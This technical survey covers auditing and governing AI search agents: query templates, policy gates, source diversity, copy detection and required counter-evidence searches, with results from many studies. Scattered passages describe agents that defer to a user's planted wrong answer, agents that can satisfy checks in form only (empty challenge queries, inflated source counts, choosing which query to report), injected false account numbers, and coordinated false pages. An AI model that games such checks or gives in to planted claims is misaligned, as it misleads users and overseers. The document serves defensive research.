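*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to make certain tool calls before it accepts their reports. The agents check numbers in company accounts, for example by testing whether the reported total assets equal the sum of their parts. Two junior auditor agents investigate each number. Each must run three checks before it can finish, covering signs, totals and breakdowns by category, and one must also look up the number's history. If an agent tries to stop early, the software rejects the attempt and lists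 the tools it still has to call.

This gate made less difference than the checks that came after it. The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and measured the share of 300 cases in which it found both the reported and the expected value.

| Version | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.33% | 88.67% |
| Without the gate | 80.00% | 88.67% |
| Without the checks | 23.33% | 62.00% |

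One explanation is that Sonnet usually runs the required tools without being forced to, so the gate has nothing to correct. An auditor may still want the gate, because it would also require any model that replaces Sonnet to run those tools.

The gate tests whether a tool ran without an error, and a tool can do that without reaching a conclusion. Likewise, a challenge query that returns nothing would satisfy the Velorin release rule. AUDITFLOW also lets an agent bypass the gate when it uses up its budget of steps. The agent must then report on whatever it has, and the software doesn't run the missing checks. A reader who knows only that the system has required tools could wrongly assume that they ran in every case, so the record should mark any report produced this way.

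*Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes stricter conditions for releasing an answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that the software has just retrieved. The answer needs at least two independent supporting sources, no detected contradiction, and documents with the right licence, jurisdiction and date. The software then releases the answer with a full receipt, releases it with a shorter receipt that omits the source passages, or withholds it and reports why.

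Le Ray calls the design a thought experiment, and nobody had built or tested the system when he published it. He set targets of at least 20% fewer confident errors, a response within 900 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and at most 2.2 times the usual cost of serving an answer. He estimated that confirming the drop in errors would take roughly 900 to 3,200 queries in each arm of a trial. The conditions are also harder to check than AUDITFLOW's, because software has to judge whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim.

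### A fixed query pack that missed evidence

The clearest measurement of what fixed queries miss comes from ARGUS, a system for auditing economics papers described in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). ARGUS examines studies that estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes in places that adopted it with changes in places that didn't. These studies rest on assumptions, such as that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the policy. ARGUS checks eleven aspects of each study, with a fixed pack of 11 to 19 search terms for each aspect. The terms for the trend assumption include "pre-trend" and "event study".

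The software searches the paper for these terms, keeps the four best-matching blocks of text and uses a language model to check whether each is relevant. If no block is relevant, ARGUS abstains on that aspect. Otherwise the model assesses whether the evidence is adequate.

On 26 economics papers, ARGUS abstained on about 40% of its assessments. Two people independently read five of the papers to check whether the evidence was really absent. ARGUS had abstained on 22 of the 55 assessments for these five, and both readers found relevant evidence for 19 of them. Vocabulary is only part of the reason. ARGUS also reads figures only through their captions, and some papers spread the relevant discussion over several sections.

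A query pack that partly works can mislead more than one that fails outright, because abstaining at least shows that the search failed. When the terms turned up a passage that was only loosely relevant, ARGUS treated the evidence as missing from the paper and rated the risk as high in 20 of 22 assessments. The readers rated only two of all 55 assessments as high risk.

The researchers also planted 33 flaws in an artificial study. ARGUS detected 25 of them, while a version that gave the model the whole paper for each aspect detected 29. That difference could be due to chance. An agent can read a whole paper but not a whole medical database, so the Velorin search can't avoid the problem this way. None of the 26 papers evaluated a climate policy in the narrow sense, so ARGUS has not been tested on the kind of study it was designed for.

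### What templates gain and lose

With templates, two runs on the same question send comparable queries, so an auditor can trace a difference in results to the database or to the values in the blanks. Templates also prevent an agent that already expects a drug to work from adding "benefits" to its query. It is less clear whether templates improve answers. In *τ-Rec-Books* (2026), a benchmark in which agents recommend books, a structured search form raised task success by 7.1 percentage points, but most of the gain came from Qwen models. This is weak evidence, from book recommendations alone, that structure can help some agents.

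The main drawback of fixed templates is that they can miss documents. If researchers first tested Velorin under a laboratory code, their early reports may never use either name that the drug blank accepts, so no query would return them. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026) notes that a review can hardly recover documents it loses at the retrieval stage.

Limits on the number of results can do similar damage. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes a system that runs a fixed library of queries over computer logs to reconstruct an attack. Some queries returned only the ten most frequent values of a field. In one case the attackers' servers had an eleventh address, and the system dropped it without warning. Raising the limit fixed the problem, but only after somebody noticed it. The limit of 50 records in the Velorin policy deserves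 as much scrutiny as the wording.

The blanks in the templates restore some of the freedom that the templates remove. If the outcome blank accepted any text, the agent could write "stroke benefits" in it. Even with closed lists, the policy permits 14 different queries (six each from the trials and challenge templates and two from the registry template), and the agent can send at most ten of them. It could search for trials on strokes and then run the challenge template on bleeding, which would satisfy the release rule but leave the claim about strokes unchallenged. A further rule could require the same outcome in both queries, but the policy's author would have to anticipate the problem.

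Designers can also control where the values come from. In *Trident* (2026), a monitor fills the blanks from trusted records and logs the source of each value. If a malicious email gives an agent a false account number for a caterer, the payment fails because the template takes the number only from the vendor records. A gateway could likewise fill the drug blank from an official register instead of using the name a manufacturer's page promotes.

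In *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, Shanto and Ramanan (2026) let a server check, complete or replace the values that a model supplied when it requested proofs about clinical data. This raised task completion by up to 23%. They also warn that a model that picks the wrong statistical test can obtain a valid proof about that test, even though it doesn't answer the intended question. A well-formed query from the wrong template can fail in the same way.

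### Published search strategies in medicine

Medical researchers have long used formal queries. A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, and its authors normally search several databases with long Boolean queries, which join terms with AND, OR and NOT. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and Waffenschmidt, 2021) provides a 16-item checklist for reporting these searches. The checklist is meant to let editors and peer reviewers verify that authors have reported every part of a search and that others could repeat it. Guidance from JBI, which trains reviewers, requires authors to give a reproducible search strategy and the date they last ran each search. The version for editors at Cochrane, a publisher of medical reviews, also lists the number of records from each source and the method for removing duplicates.

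Unlike a query policy, the PRISMA-S checklist applies after authors have searched, and nothing in it stops them from choosing slanted terms or revising the query once they have seen the results. It relies on readers to find flaws in the published query. For example, a librarian can point out a missing synonym and run a better query. One item asks authors to describe any peer review of the search strategy, so they can comply by reporting that there was none.

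An agent can produce this kind of report automatically. *PARIS* (2026) describes a fixed workflow of agents for systematic reviews that logs the exact address of every query and the number of results. Its developers compared the agents' specifications with the 27 items of PRISMA, the broader reporting standard that PRISMA-S extends. By their own assessment, the workflow fully supports reporting the search strategy but does not support the items on appraising the studies and rating the certainty of the evidence.

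For most questions, publishing the queries is probably the better starting point, because it takes almost no work and can't cause the agent to miss a document. Templates are worth the extra work when the same kind of question comes up repeatedly or when the operator has a stake in the answer.

### Who writes the policy, and which version applied

An operator who writes the templates can build a slant into them and still show that every query complied. The manufacturer of Velorin, for example, could leave "death" off the list of outcomes if it ran the agent. A client, a regulator or an independent librarian would have less reason to slant the templates, but would need to know the subject and the database. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) describes search strategies written by people as expensive and partly subjective, and automated ones as prone to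 missing studies unless experts contribute a lot. It proposes having language models draft the queries in stages. For a policy that will govern many searches, an expert should at least review the draft and test whether it finds studies already known to be relevant.

Policies also need updates as drugs acquire new names and databases change their indexing terms. Someone has to decide who may approve these changes. They should take effect between runs, because an operator who can edit the policy during a run can add a template to fit a query that the gateway has just refused.

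The commitment to each call therefore includes the policy version. Without it, an operator could permit the query "Velorin benefits stroke" in December and claim that the same rule applied to a search in October. The version should be a hash of the whole policy, including the templates, lists of permitted values, result limits and release rule, because the operator could change the rules and keep a label such as "version 3". Le Ray's design identifies its policies, models and source lists by SHA-256 hashes for this purpose. An outside timestamp on the hash would also show that the policy existed before the search began, but not that the operator wrote it before seeing the question, so a client who worries about tailored rules should ask for a policy older than the request.

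An auditor who has the right version of the policy can rerun it over the recorded history and compare the new verdicts with the original ones. The record has to include the refused calls and the facts behind each decision, such as the lists in force and the number of queries left. Sankar and colleagues replayed the logs of their customer-service agents this way and reproduced all 7,720 decisions.

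## How can an agent be made to draw on different sources?

The agent's answer about Velorin cites a journal article and a news story, but both rest on a single trial. A query template can keep the word "benefits" out of a search, but it can't ensure that the results come from different sources. To ensure that, the policy needs a diversification constraint, a rule requiring queries or sources to differ by a stated measure.

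### Queries, documents and origins

A rule can require variety in the queries an agent sends, the documents it selects from the results, or the original sources of the information in those documents.

| What must differ | Example of a rule | What the gateway computes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | No two web searches may share more than 40% of their words | Words in both queries, divided by all the different words in the two |
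| Documents | No two selected pages may have a cosine similarity above 0.9 | The similarity of the pages' vectors under a named embedding model |
| Origins | No origin may supply more than half of the cited pages | Each origin's share of the pages |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

The query rule would have blocked call 2 of the Velorin search, because "Velorin stroke prevention" and "Velorin benefits stroke" share two of their four distinct words, or 50%. "Velorin side effects" shares only one word in five with either of them, so the gateway would allow it. But word overlap is a crude guide to a query's meaning. "Velorin prevents stroke" and "Velorin causes stroke" also overlap by 50%, so the rule would block whichever came second, even though they describe opposite effects.

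The gateway could compare results instead. Calls 1 and 2 returned 13 different links between them, seven of which appeared in both lists. The gateway can detect this overlap only after the second search has run, so it can't block that search, but it can leave it out when counting towards a required number of different searches. A policy could also require different kinds of query. To test their software, Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reworded each query in 11 ways that fall into seven categories, including comparison, sceptical and independent-source queries. A template for each category would make such a requirement checkable.

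### Maximal marginal relevance

The best-known method for selecting documents that don't repeat one another is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) presented in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. It selects one document at a time. Each remaining document d gets a score:

score(d) = λ · sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s)

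Here q is the query, s is any document already selected, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term raises the score of documents relevant to the query, and the second subtracts a penalty based on how similar d is to the selected document it most resembles. The software takes the document with the highest score, recalculates the penalties and repeats. When λ = 1, it ranks by relevance alone.

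Suppose the Velorin agent may read three of five pages, with λ = 0.7. The press release is the most relevant, so it comes first.

| Page | Relevance | Similarity to press release | Score for second pick | Similarity to journal article | Score for third pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | 0.90 | – | Already selected | – | Already selected |
| News story rewriting it | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.331 | 0.58 | 0.331 |
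| Journal article | 0.85 | 0.60 | **0.415** | – | Already selected |
| Report on bleeding | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.35 | **0.385** |
| History of the company | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.195 | 0.05 | 0.195 |

Ranking by relevance alone would have selected the news story, whereas MMR selects the report on bleeding. The result depends heavily on λ. At λ = 0.3, the second pick would be the company history, which scores 0.055, ahead of the report on bleeding at 0 and the journal article at −0.165. Carbonell and Goldstein suggest a λ of around 0.3 for surveying a subject and around 0.7 for a later, more focused query.

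### The effective number of sources

A rule that counts outlets ignores how unevenly they contribute. If 11 pages come from one outlet and one page comes from another, the count is two, although the agent has relied almost entirely on the first. The effective number of sources corrects for this. It is exp(H), where H is the entropy of the source shares:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is the fraction of pages from one source. If four sources contribute equally, exp(H) is 4, and if one source supplies every page, it is 1. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate an effective number of species.

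Suppose the Velorin agent reads twelve pages, six from one outlet, three from a second, two from a third and one from a fourth. The entropy is 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.299 + 0.207 = 1.20, which gives about 3.3 effective sources. If the pages from the second and third outlets are reprints of the first outlet's story, the counts by origin are 11 and 1, the entropy is 0.287, and the effective number is only about 1.3. A rule that counts domains gives four in both cases. The effective number falls only because the second calculation groups pages by origin, which requires knowing who copied whom.

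An agent can also raise the number without learning anything. It would reach a perfect 4 by domain if it discarded all but one page from each outlet. Or it could open a dozen unrelated sites and ignore them when writing the answer. Calculating the shares over the pages that the answer cites keeps unused sites from raising the number, but doesn't prevent the discarding.

### Reprints, owners and shared datasets

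Two sources are different if they differ by some measure, such as wording or web address. They are independent if each gathered its information separately. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how often news sources are different but not independent. It compared 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection, so the near-copies of many articles were missing.

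They then classified 150 of the matching pairs. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same news-agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 they had licensed the same material. In eight pairs both had reproduced the same press release, and in one pair a site had republished the other outlet's article. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login notices. Common ownership therefore explains nearly as many duplicates as agency copy, and a reader who doesn't know who owns the outlets is less likely to notice it.

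Repeating a false claim can make a language model more likely to accept it. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of them after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. A note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made little difference to either model. The note reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero, but it also led the model to reject true claims that it would otherwise have believed. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that attributing evidence to a source changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing confirms the attribution. It is safer for the gateway to remove copies before the model reads them than to ask the model to discount them.

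Finding the copies is harder. The study's text-matching software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. A rule that excludes documents for being too similar has the same weakness, because it removes lightly edited reprints but admits reworded copies.

A second test compares facts instead of wording. It calculates the share of names, dates and figures in a later report that don't appear in the earlier one, and treats the later report as a copy if that share is below 40%. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. However, journalists who rewrite agency copy usually add their own details, and the test caught only 11 of 63 such articles. When the researchers applied both tests to real articles with inserted claims and showed phi4 one report from each group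 of copies, it accepted 14% of the false claims spread by rewriting, compared with 67% when it saw every report. Its acceptance rate for true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points.

Scientific papers can share an origin without sharing any text. Call 4 of the Velorin search returned four abstracts about the same trial. They might have different authors, journals and conclusions, but if the trial's randomisation failed, all four are wrong. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, call the underlying report, experiment or dataset an evidence root. They examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a check for correctness. In 85 of them (33%), the citations led back to too few independent roots to count as corroboration.

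Sharing a dataset doesn't make a second paper worthless, because it may correct an error in the first paper's analysis. If n estimates are equally precise and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is worth this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four papers with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and at a correlation of 1 they provide only as much as a single paper. The correlation is hard to determine because nobody can read it off a real set of papers. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) sets four levels of dependence artificially to compare remedies, such as removing duplicates or discounting overlap, with the exact answer from probability theory.

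*Grading the Narrators* (2026) takes a simpler approach and compares sources by recorded attributes, including their authors and upstream sources. In one of its experiments, the two sources came from separate editorial communities, but both were Wikimedia projects. The paper therefore presents the result as evidence that the software works, not as a clean test of independence.

### Coordinated false pages

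Sources can also agree on a false story without copying one another, and removing copies does not help in that case. In the experiment with real news articles, phi4 accepted 62% of such claims when given every report and 61% after the software had removed the reports it classified as copies.

When coordinated pages crowd out other evidence, a better query may still find it. Zhao, Zou and Liu (2026) tested this in *Socrates-RAG* with 48 fictional worlds, each with a question about an invented person, archive and vault. The agent starts with a provisional notice, a guide to verification and two pages that give the same false answer. The collection it can search contains an official record and three more pages with the false answer. In 24 worlds, the record answers the question. In the other 24, it names only the archive and a storage rule, and the agent has to search for that rule to find a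 second record with the full answer.

Socrates-RAG has a language model name one unresolved fact that would decide between the competing answers, and then search for it. The model puts whatever it finds into the next query. In the control, the same model wrote ordinary search queries. Both versions could send two queries and read three results per query.

| | Socrates-RAG | Ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
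| Correct, one record needed | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Correct, two records needed | 21 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Correct overall | 45 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Wrong answers released | 0 | 1 |

The overall difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.039). In seven of the eight worlds where only Socrates-RAG succeeded, its second query included the archive or rule that its first query had found. The ordinary queries kept combining broad terms for the person, archive and vault, and returned more of the planted pages. Each query returns three results, so three planted pages that match a broad query better than the record does are enough to keep it out of the results. If the query names the storage rule, the record ranks first, and would still do so with a thousand more planted pages.

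Two existing defences filter or combine pages that an agent has already retrieved. One gave the false answer in every world, and the other gave it in half the worlds and declined to answer in the rest. Neither could have succeeded, because the true record was not among the pages they received. For the same reason, MMR can't help when a search's results all come from the same campaign.

Some conditions of the experiment favoured Socrates-RAG. The official records were labelled as signed, and the software released an answer only if it cited them, whereas an agent on the open web has to work out which record is authoritative. The search engine only counted matching words, and nobody had adapted the planted pages to the method. Socrates-RAG also produced 84% more output text and took 60% longer. When the starting pages already showed the records' identifiers, ordinary queries solved 11 of 12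 trial worlds and Socrates-RAG solved all 12.

### Gains and losses in accuracy

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of variety when every document contains enough to answer the question. The 1,900 questions were about fictional events, so the models could not answer from memory. Each model received one document, five copies of it, five paraphrases, or five documents of different genres: news, blog, social media, corporate and encyclopedia.

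| Share of answers correct | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 53.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five copies | 52.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases | 56.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five genres | 77.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% |
| One encyclopedia article (551 questions) | 70.1% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 82.4% |

Variety raised accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points, while repetition barely raised it. Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity itself. The last row, which comes from a separate comparison on a different set of questions, suggests a simpler explanation for much of the gain. Any set of five genres includes an encyclopedia article, and one such article alone was nearly as good as all five documents, or slightly better for Gemma. Variety may help mainly by making it more likely that at least one document is clear,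 which is still useful to an agent that can't tell in advance which document that will be.

Real search results also contain pages that don't answer the question, and selecting for variety can then do harm. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) compared MMR at λ = 0.7 with selection by relevance alone, on questions that need evidence from more than one article. Each method selected five passages from each pool of candidates, first from ordinary pools and then from pools with many near-copies added. The figures are the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

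| Questions and pool | Relevance only | MMR | Switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 50.8% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| HotpotQA, many copies | 41.7% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, ordinary | 63.4% | 59.3% | 63.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, many copies | 49.5% | 55.5% | 55.4% |

On HotpotQA, MMR began to find more of the needed evidence with surprisingly few duplicates in the pool. The threshold was somewhere between 0.12% and 0.30% of passage pairs being near-copies, or about 6 to 15 of the 4,950 pairs in a pool of 100 passages. The test was deliberately harsh, since half of the copies came from passages that the question needed. The gains were usually smaller when the duplication came from overlapping text extracts, as it does in ordinary software.

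The switching rule chooses between the two methods for each question. It applies exp(H) to the similarities among the five most relevant passages, which gives an effective number of distinct documents. If the question needs more pieces of evidence than that, the software uses MMR. The researchers took the number of pieces needed from the benchmarks' labels, but a deployed agent would have to estimate it.

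Other results support using MMR selectively. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that MMR consistently worsened rankings in single-domain collections. The most worrying case for an auditor is ArguAna, a test of finding the counter-argument to a given argument, where MMR cut the ranking score from 38.3 to 0.2 out of 100. An argument and its rebuttal use much the same language, so a method that avoids the documents most similar to the query discards the one it should find. For the Velorin agent, MMR makes sense on web and news searches, where reprints are common, but much less sense on a curated medical database.

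### Weak sources and quality thresholds

A rule that demands variety may force an agent to read worse sources, which can make its answers less accurate even when those sources contain the right answer. Across the four models in Ross and colleagues' data, a single encyclopedia article led to a correct answer 80% of the time and a single social media page only 53%.

The usual reply is to apply a quality threshold first and diversify among the documents that pass. Carbonell and Goldstein's original method already works this way, because MMR reorders only documents above a minimum relevance. Relevance is not reliability, though, so Zhou and colleagues propose a score for hidden interests. Reviewers rate a page from 0 to 1 on its stake in the question (I), how strongly it advocates one side (A), how poorly it discloses its interest (O) and how independent it appears (P). The score is their geometric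 mean:

S = (I · A · O · P)^(1/4)

One study scored 186 pages from 20 searches. Excluding pages that scored 0.5 or above left 62% of the evidence, weighted by search rank, and at least three pages for 19 of the 20 searches. A stricter threshold of 0.4 left 46% of the evidence and at least three pages for 17 searches. Each page had only one reviewer, and the study didn't test whether the remaining pages produced better answers.

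Because the ratings are multiplied, a page that fully discloses its interest gets 0 for O and therefore 0 overall, so the manufacturer's press release about Velorin would pass. The score is a way to find disguised advertising, so the policy would need a separate limit on pages from interested parties.

Thresholds also cause problems when too few sources exist. Only one Velorin trial has published results, so a policy that demands three independent origins would either block every answer about Velorin or push the agent towards blogs and rewritten press releases. It would be better to let the agent answer from one trial, provided the answer says that it relies on only one.

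### What the record can establish

An auditor can recompute any measure of difference from a sufficiently detailed record. Questions about independence usually need information that the agent never retrieved.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| How many words do two queries share? | The recorded queries |
| Did MMR really select these pages? | Every candidate, including the rejected ones, with λ and the version of the embedding model |
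| What share of the citations came from each domain? | The cited addresses |
| Do two outlets have the same owner? | A company register |
| Did one story copy another? | Agency credits, publication times, and errors or quotations in common |
| Do two papers use the same patients? | Trial registration numbers or the papers' methods sections |
| Did two sources coordinate? | Usually an investigation of the people behind them |

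Some of this outside evidence may be in the saved pages. For instance, an agency credit at the top of a story shows that the story came from the agency, though an outlet can easily delete the credit. Similar publication times are weaker evidence of a shared source, because two reporters at the same press conference will also publish within the hour.

To enforce a rule about origins, the gateway needs a list that assigns each page or outlet to an origin, and whoever maintains that list has considerable influence over the result. An operator could list three titles with one owner as separate origins and raise the effective number without changing the search. The list should therefore be part of the policy version included in each commitment, so that the operator can't revise it afterwards. Counting by domain can also undercount origins, since a single medical database holds papers from thousands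 of research groups. In the twelve-page example, an auditor who suspects the reprints but can't prove them could report both figures, 3.3 by outlet and 1.3 if the suspicion is right, and name the pages that account for the difference.

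## Does a required search for counter-evidence improve the answer?

An agent can read a dozen independent sources and still have searched only for evidence that supports its answer. A challenge query is a search for evidence against the agent's current answer, and a gateway can withhold that answer until the agent has run one.

A required search for counter-evidence can improve the answer only if the search retrieves opposing evidence and the agent opens it and uses it when deciding what to answer. Suppose a small trial found that Velorin had no effect on strokes. The query might miss the trial, or the agent might see the title in the results and open something else. The agent might also read the whole article and still answer that Velorin cuts the risk of stroke by 25%.

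The agent should commit to the challenge query before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could send three critical queries, find the trial with one of them, and report another that returned nothing as its challenge. The gateway can prevent this by recording the draft answer, the query, the database and the label "challenge" before it sends the query. The agent can still send follow-up queries, but they can't replace the first one in the record. This doesn't stop an operator from trying out queries off the record beforehand.

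### Confirmation bias in a guessing game

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers" and tries 8, 10, 12 will be told that the triple fits and won't discover the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal it, because that triple also fits the rule but includes odd numbers. Only six participants got the rule right on their first announcement. On average, they had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among the others.

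In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this game with eleven language models, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. Each played 80 games of 45 turns, stating a guess and testing a triple in every turn. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tested triples that didn't fit their guesses tended to succeed more often.

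The researchers then tried two instructions that help people. The first was to build a triple that was opposite to the last one in some respect. The second was to find two complementary rules at once, so that a "no" for one rule counted as a "yes" for the other. The reported rise in success, from 42% to 56% averaged over the two instructions, matches only the results for the six models that reason at length before answering. In the other five, the first instruction raised average success from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%.

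Later psychologists pointed out that testing an example that fits the guess can also refute the guess, if the true rule is narrower. The agent's answer about Velorin is too broad in this way. An ordinary search for trials led to the article showing that every patient had already had a stroke, so ordinary queries, as well as challenge queries, can expose a wrong answer. The game is also easier than a search in one respect, because its feedback is always true and the model gets it without having to open anything.

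### Ten models and a planted wrong answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured where searching agents go wrong. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents that were typically 17 or 18 words long, and tested ten models in three experiments. The confirmation bias experiment used 200 worlds. In one of them, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three firsthand records from the time name Dagny Vantiel, the correct answer, and three later records name Maren Corvane.

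In the control condition, the agent received only the question. In the other condition, the user planted a wrong answer by saying they believed it was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The agent could make up to eight tool calls to search or open documents. Because a program had written every document, the researchers knew which ones opposed the planted answer and could record whether the agent retrieved and opened at least one. The table shows the effect of planting the wrong answer, with the first three columns of figures in percentage points.

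| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in runs that retrieved counter-evidence | Drop in runs that opened it | Gave the planted answer after opening it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% | Retrieval |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% | Retrieval |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% | Opening |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% | Use |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% | Use |
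| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% | Use |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | None detected | None detected | 0–1% | None detected |

The researchers excluded the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, from this comparison because it returned many empty responses, and more of them in one condition than in the other.

The two GPT models rarely saw the opposing documents because they searched for the name the user suggested. The share of Luna's queries containing that name rose from 14% to 79%. The search engine matched keywords, so those queries mostly returned documents about the wrong candidate. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna was looking for support or repeating the user's words. Leaving the name out of a query would probably have helped in either case, since Sol never gave the planted answer after opening an opposing document.

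MiniMax, by contrast, opened counter-evidence in about two thirds of its runs but still gave the planted answer in 45% of those, up from 23% when the user suggested nothing. These percentages count any wrong answer that mentions the planted name, so they may be slightly too high.

Deference to the user could explain much of the loss in accuracy. When the user suggested the correct answer, accuracy rose by as much as 30.5 points. None of the nine models showed a detectable loss when asked to state its own hypothesis before searching. The comparison is rough, because a model's own hypotheses differ in content from the planted ones and are sometimes right. It still suggests that a challenge query is most useful when the user's question already suggests an answer, as in "I think Velorin prevents strokes, can you check?"

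### Telling the agent to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu then planted the wrong answer again for six of the models and added one of two instructions to the system prompt. The first told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis". The second told it to read at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The figures are changes in percentage points compared with planting the answer without either instruction.

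| Model | Search for counter-evidence: opening | Search for counter-evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opening | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

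The first instruction led agents using the GPT models and Qwen3-Next to open more counter-evidence and give more correct answers, and the two increases were almost the same size. The second instruction had a weaker effect, perhaps because an agent that has searched only for Maren Corvane may never see another candidate to read about.

GLM-5's 30.1-point gain is harder to explain, because the model opened counter-evidence almost exactly as often as before. It gained more than it had lost to the planted answer, so the instruction must have changed what it did with the documents. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate, and the experiment doesn't show why.

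An auditor who counted opened documents would therefore have wrongly concluded that GLM-5 had not really changed and that MiniMax had improved. The researchers describe these tests as exploratory. The tests also used instructions, which an agent can ignore. A gateway can guarantee that a challenge query runs by withholding the answer until it does, but it can't reproduce whatever the instruction changed in GLM-5's reading.

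### The order of results and the timing of the challenge

In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the search results. The first page always held one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral document, and the agent had three tool calls. Moving the document that supported the wrong answer to the top increased how often agents adopted that answer by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models where the researchers detected an effect. The effect was smallest for GLM-5, partly because it declined to choose an answer in 89% of its runs. For Fable 5, even the direction of the effect is uncertain because some responses are missing.

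The order mattered much less when the prompt contained all the evidence in full and the agents didn't have to search. The researchers then detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next, of 7.5 points. The two set-ups differ in several ways, including the extra step of opening a document, so it isn't clear which difference reduces the effect. A gateway could still give the agent the full text of the top results from its supporting and challenge queries together, instead of leaving the contrary ones at the bottom of a list. The benefit might be smaller with real articles than with one-sentence documents.

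In the third experiment, the researchers gave each agent a history of ten fruitless search steps and checked whether it then switched to a more productive line of search. Compared with an equally long neutral history, the fruitless one made switching less likely in eight of the nine models tested. The drop was 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 in the other seven. An agent that sends its challenge query only after a long investigation may similarly be less likely to change its answer. If so, the rule should require the challenge as soon as the agent has a draft answer.

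### Searching against the answer or just searching again

A challenge query adds a search, and the extra search alone might explain an improvement in the answer. *Forensic Paired Auditing of Multi-Hop Retrieval with Pair-ID* (Du, 2026) provides a useful comparison, using a small model, Qwen3-4B, and 1,024 questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model first answered from five retrieved passages. Before the system received any further feedback, a planner committed to two queries, one to find missing evidence and one to challenge the first answer.

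| What the system did next | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Kept the first answer | 43.5% |
| Always ran the challenge query | 54.20% |
| Always ran a query for a gap that the model had diagnosed in its evidence | 57.03% |
| Chose one of five actions and returned the resulting answer | 53.58% |
| Chose one of five actions, then let a verifier pick the answer | 45.48% |

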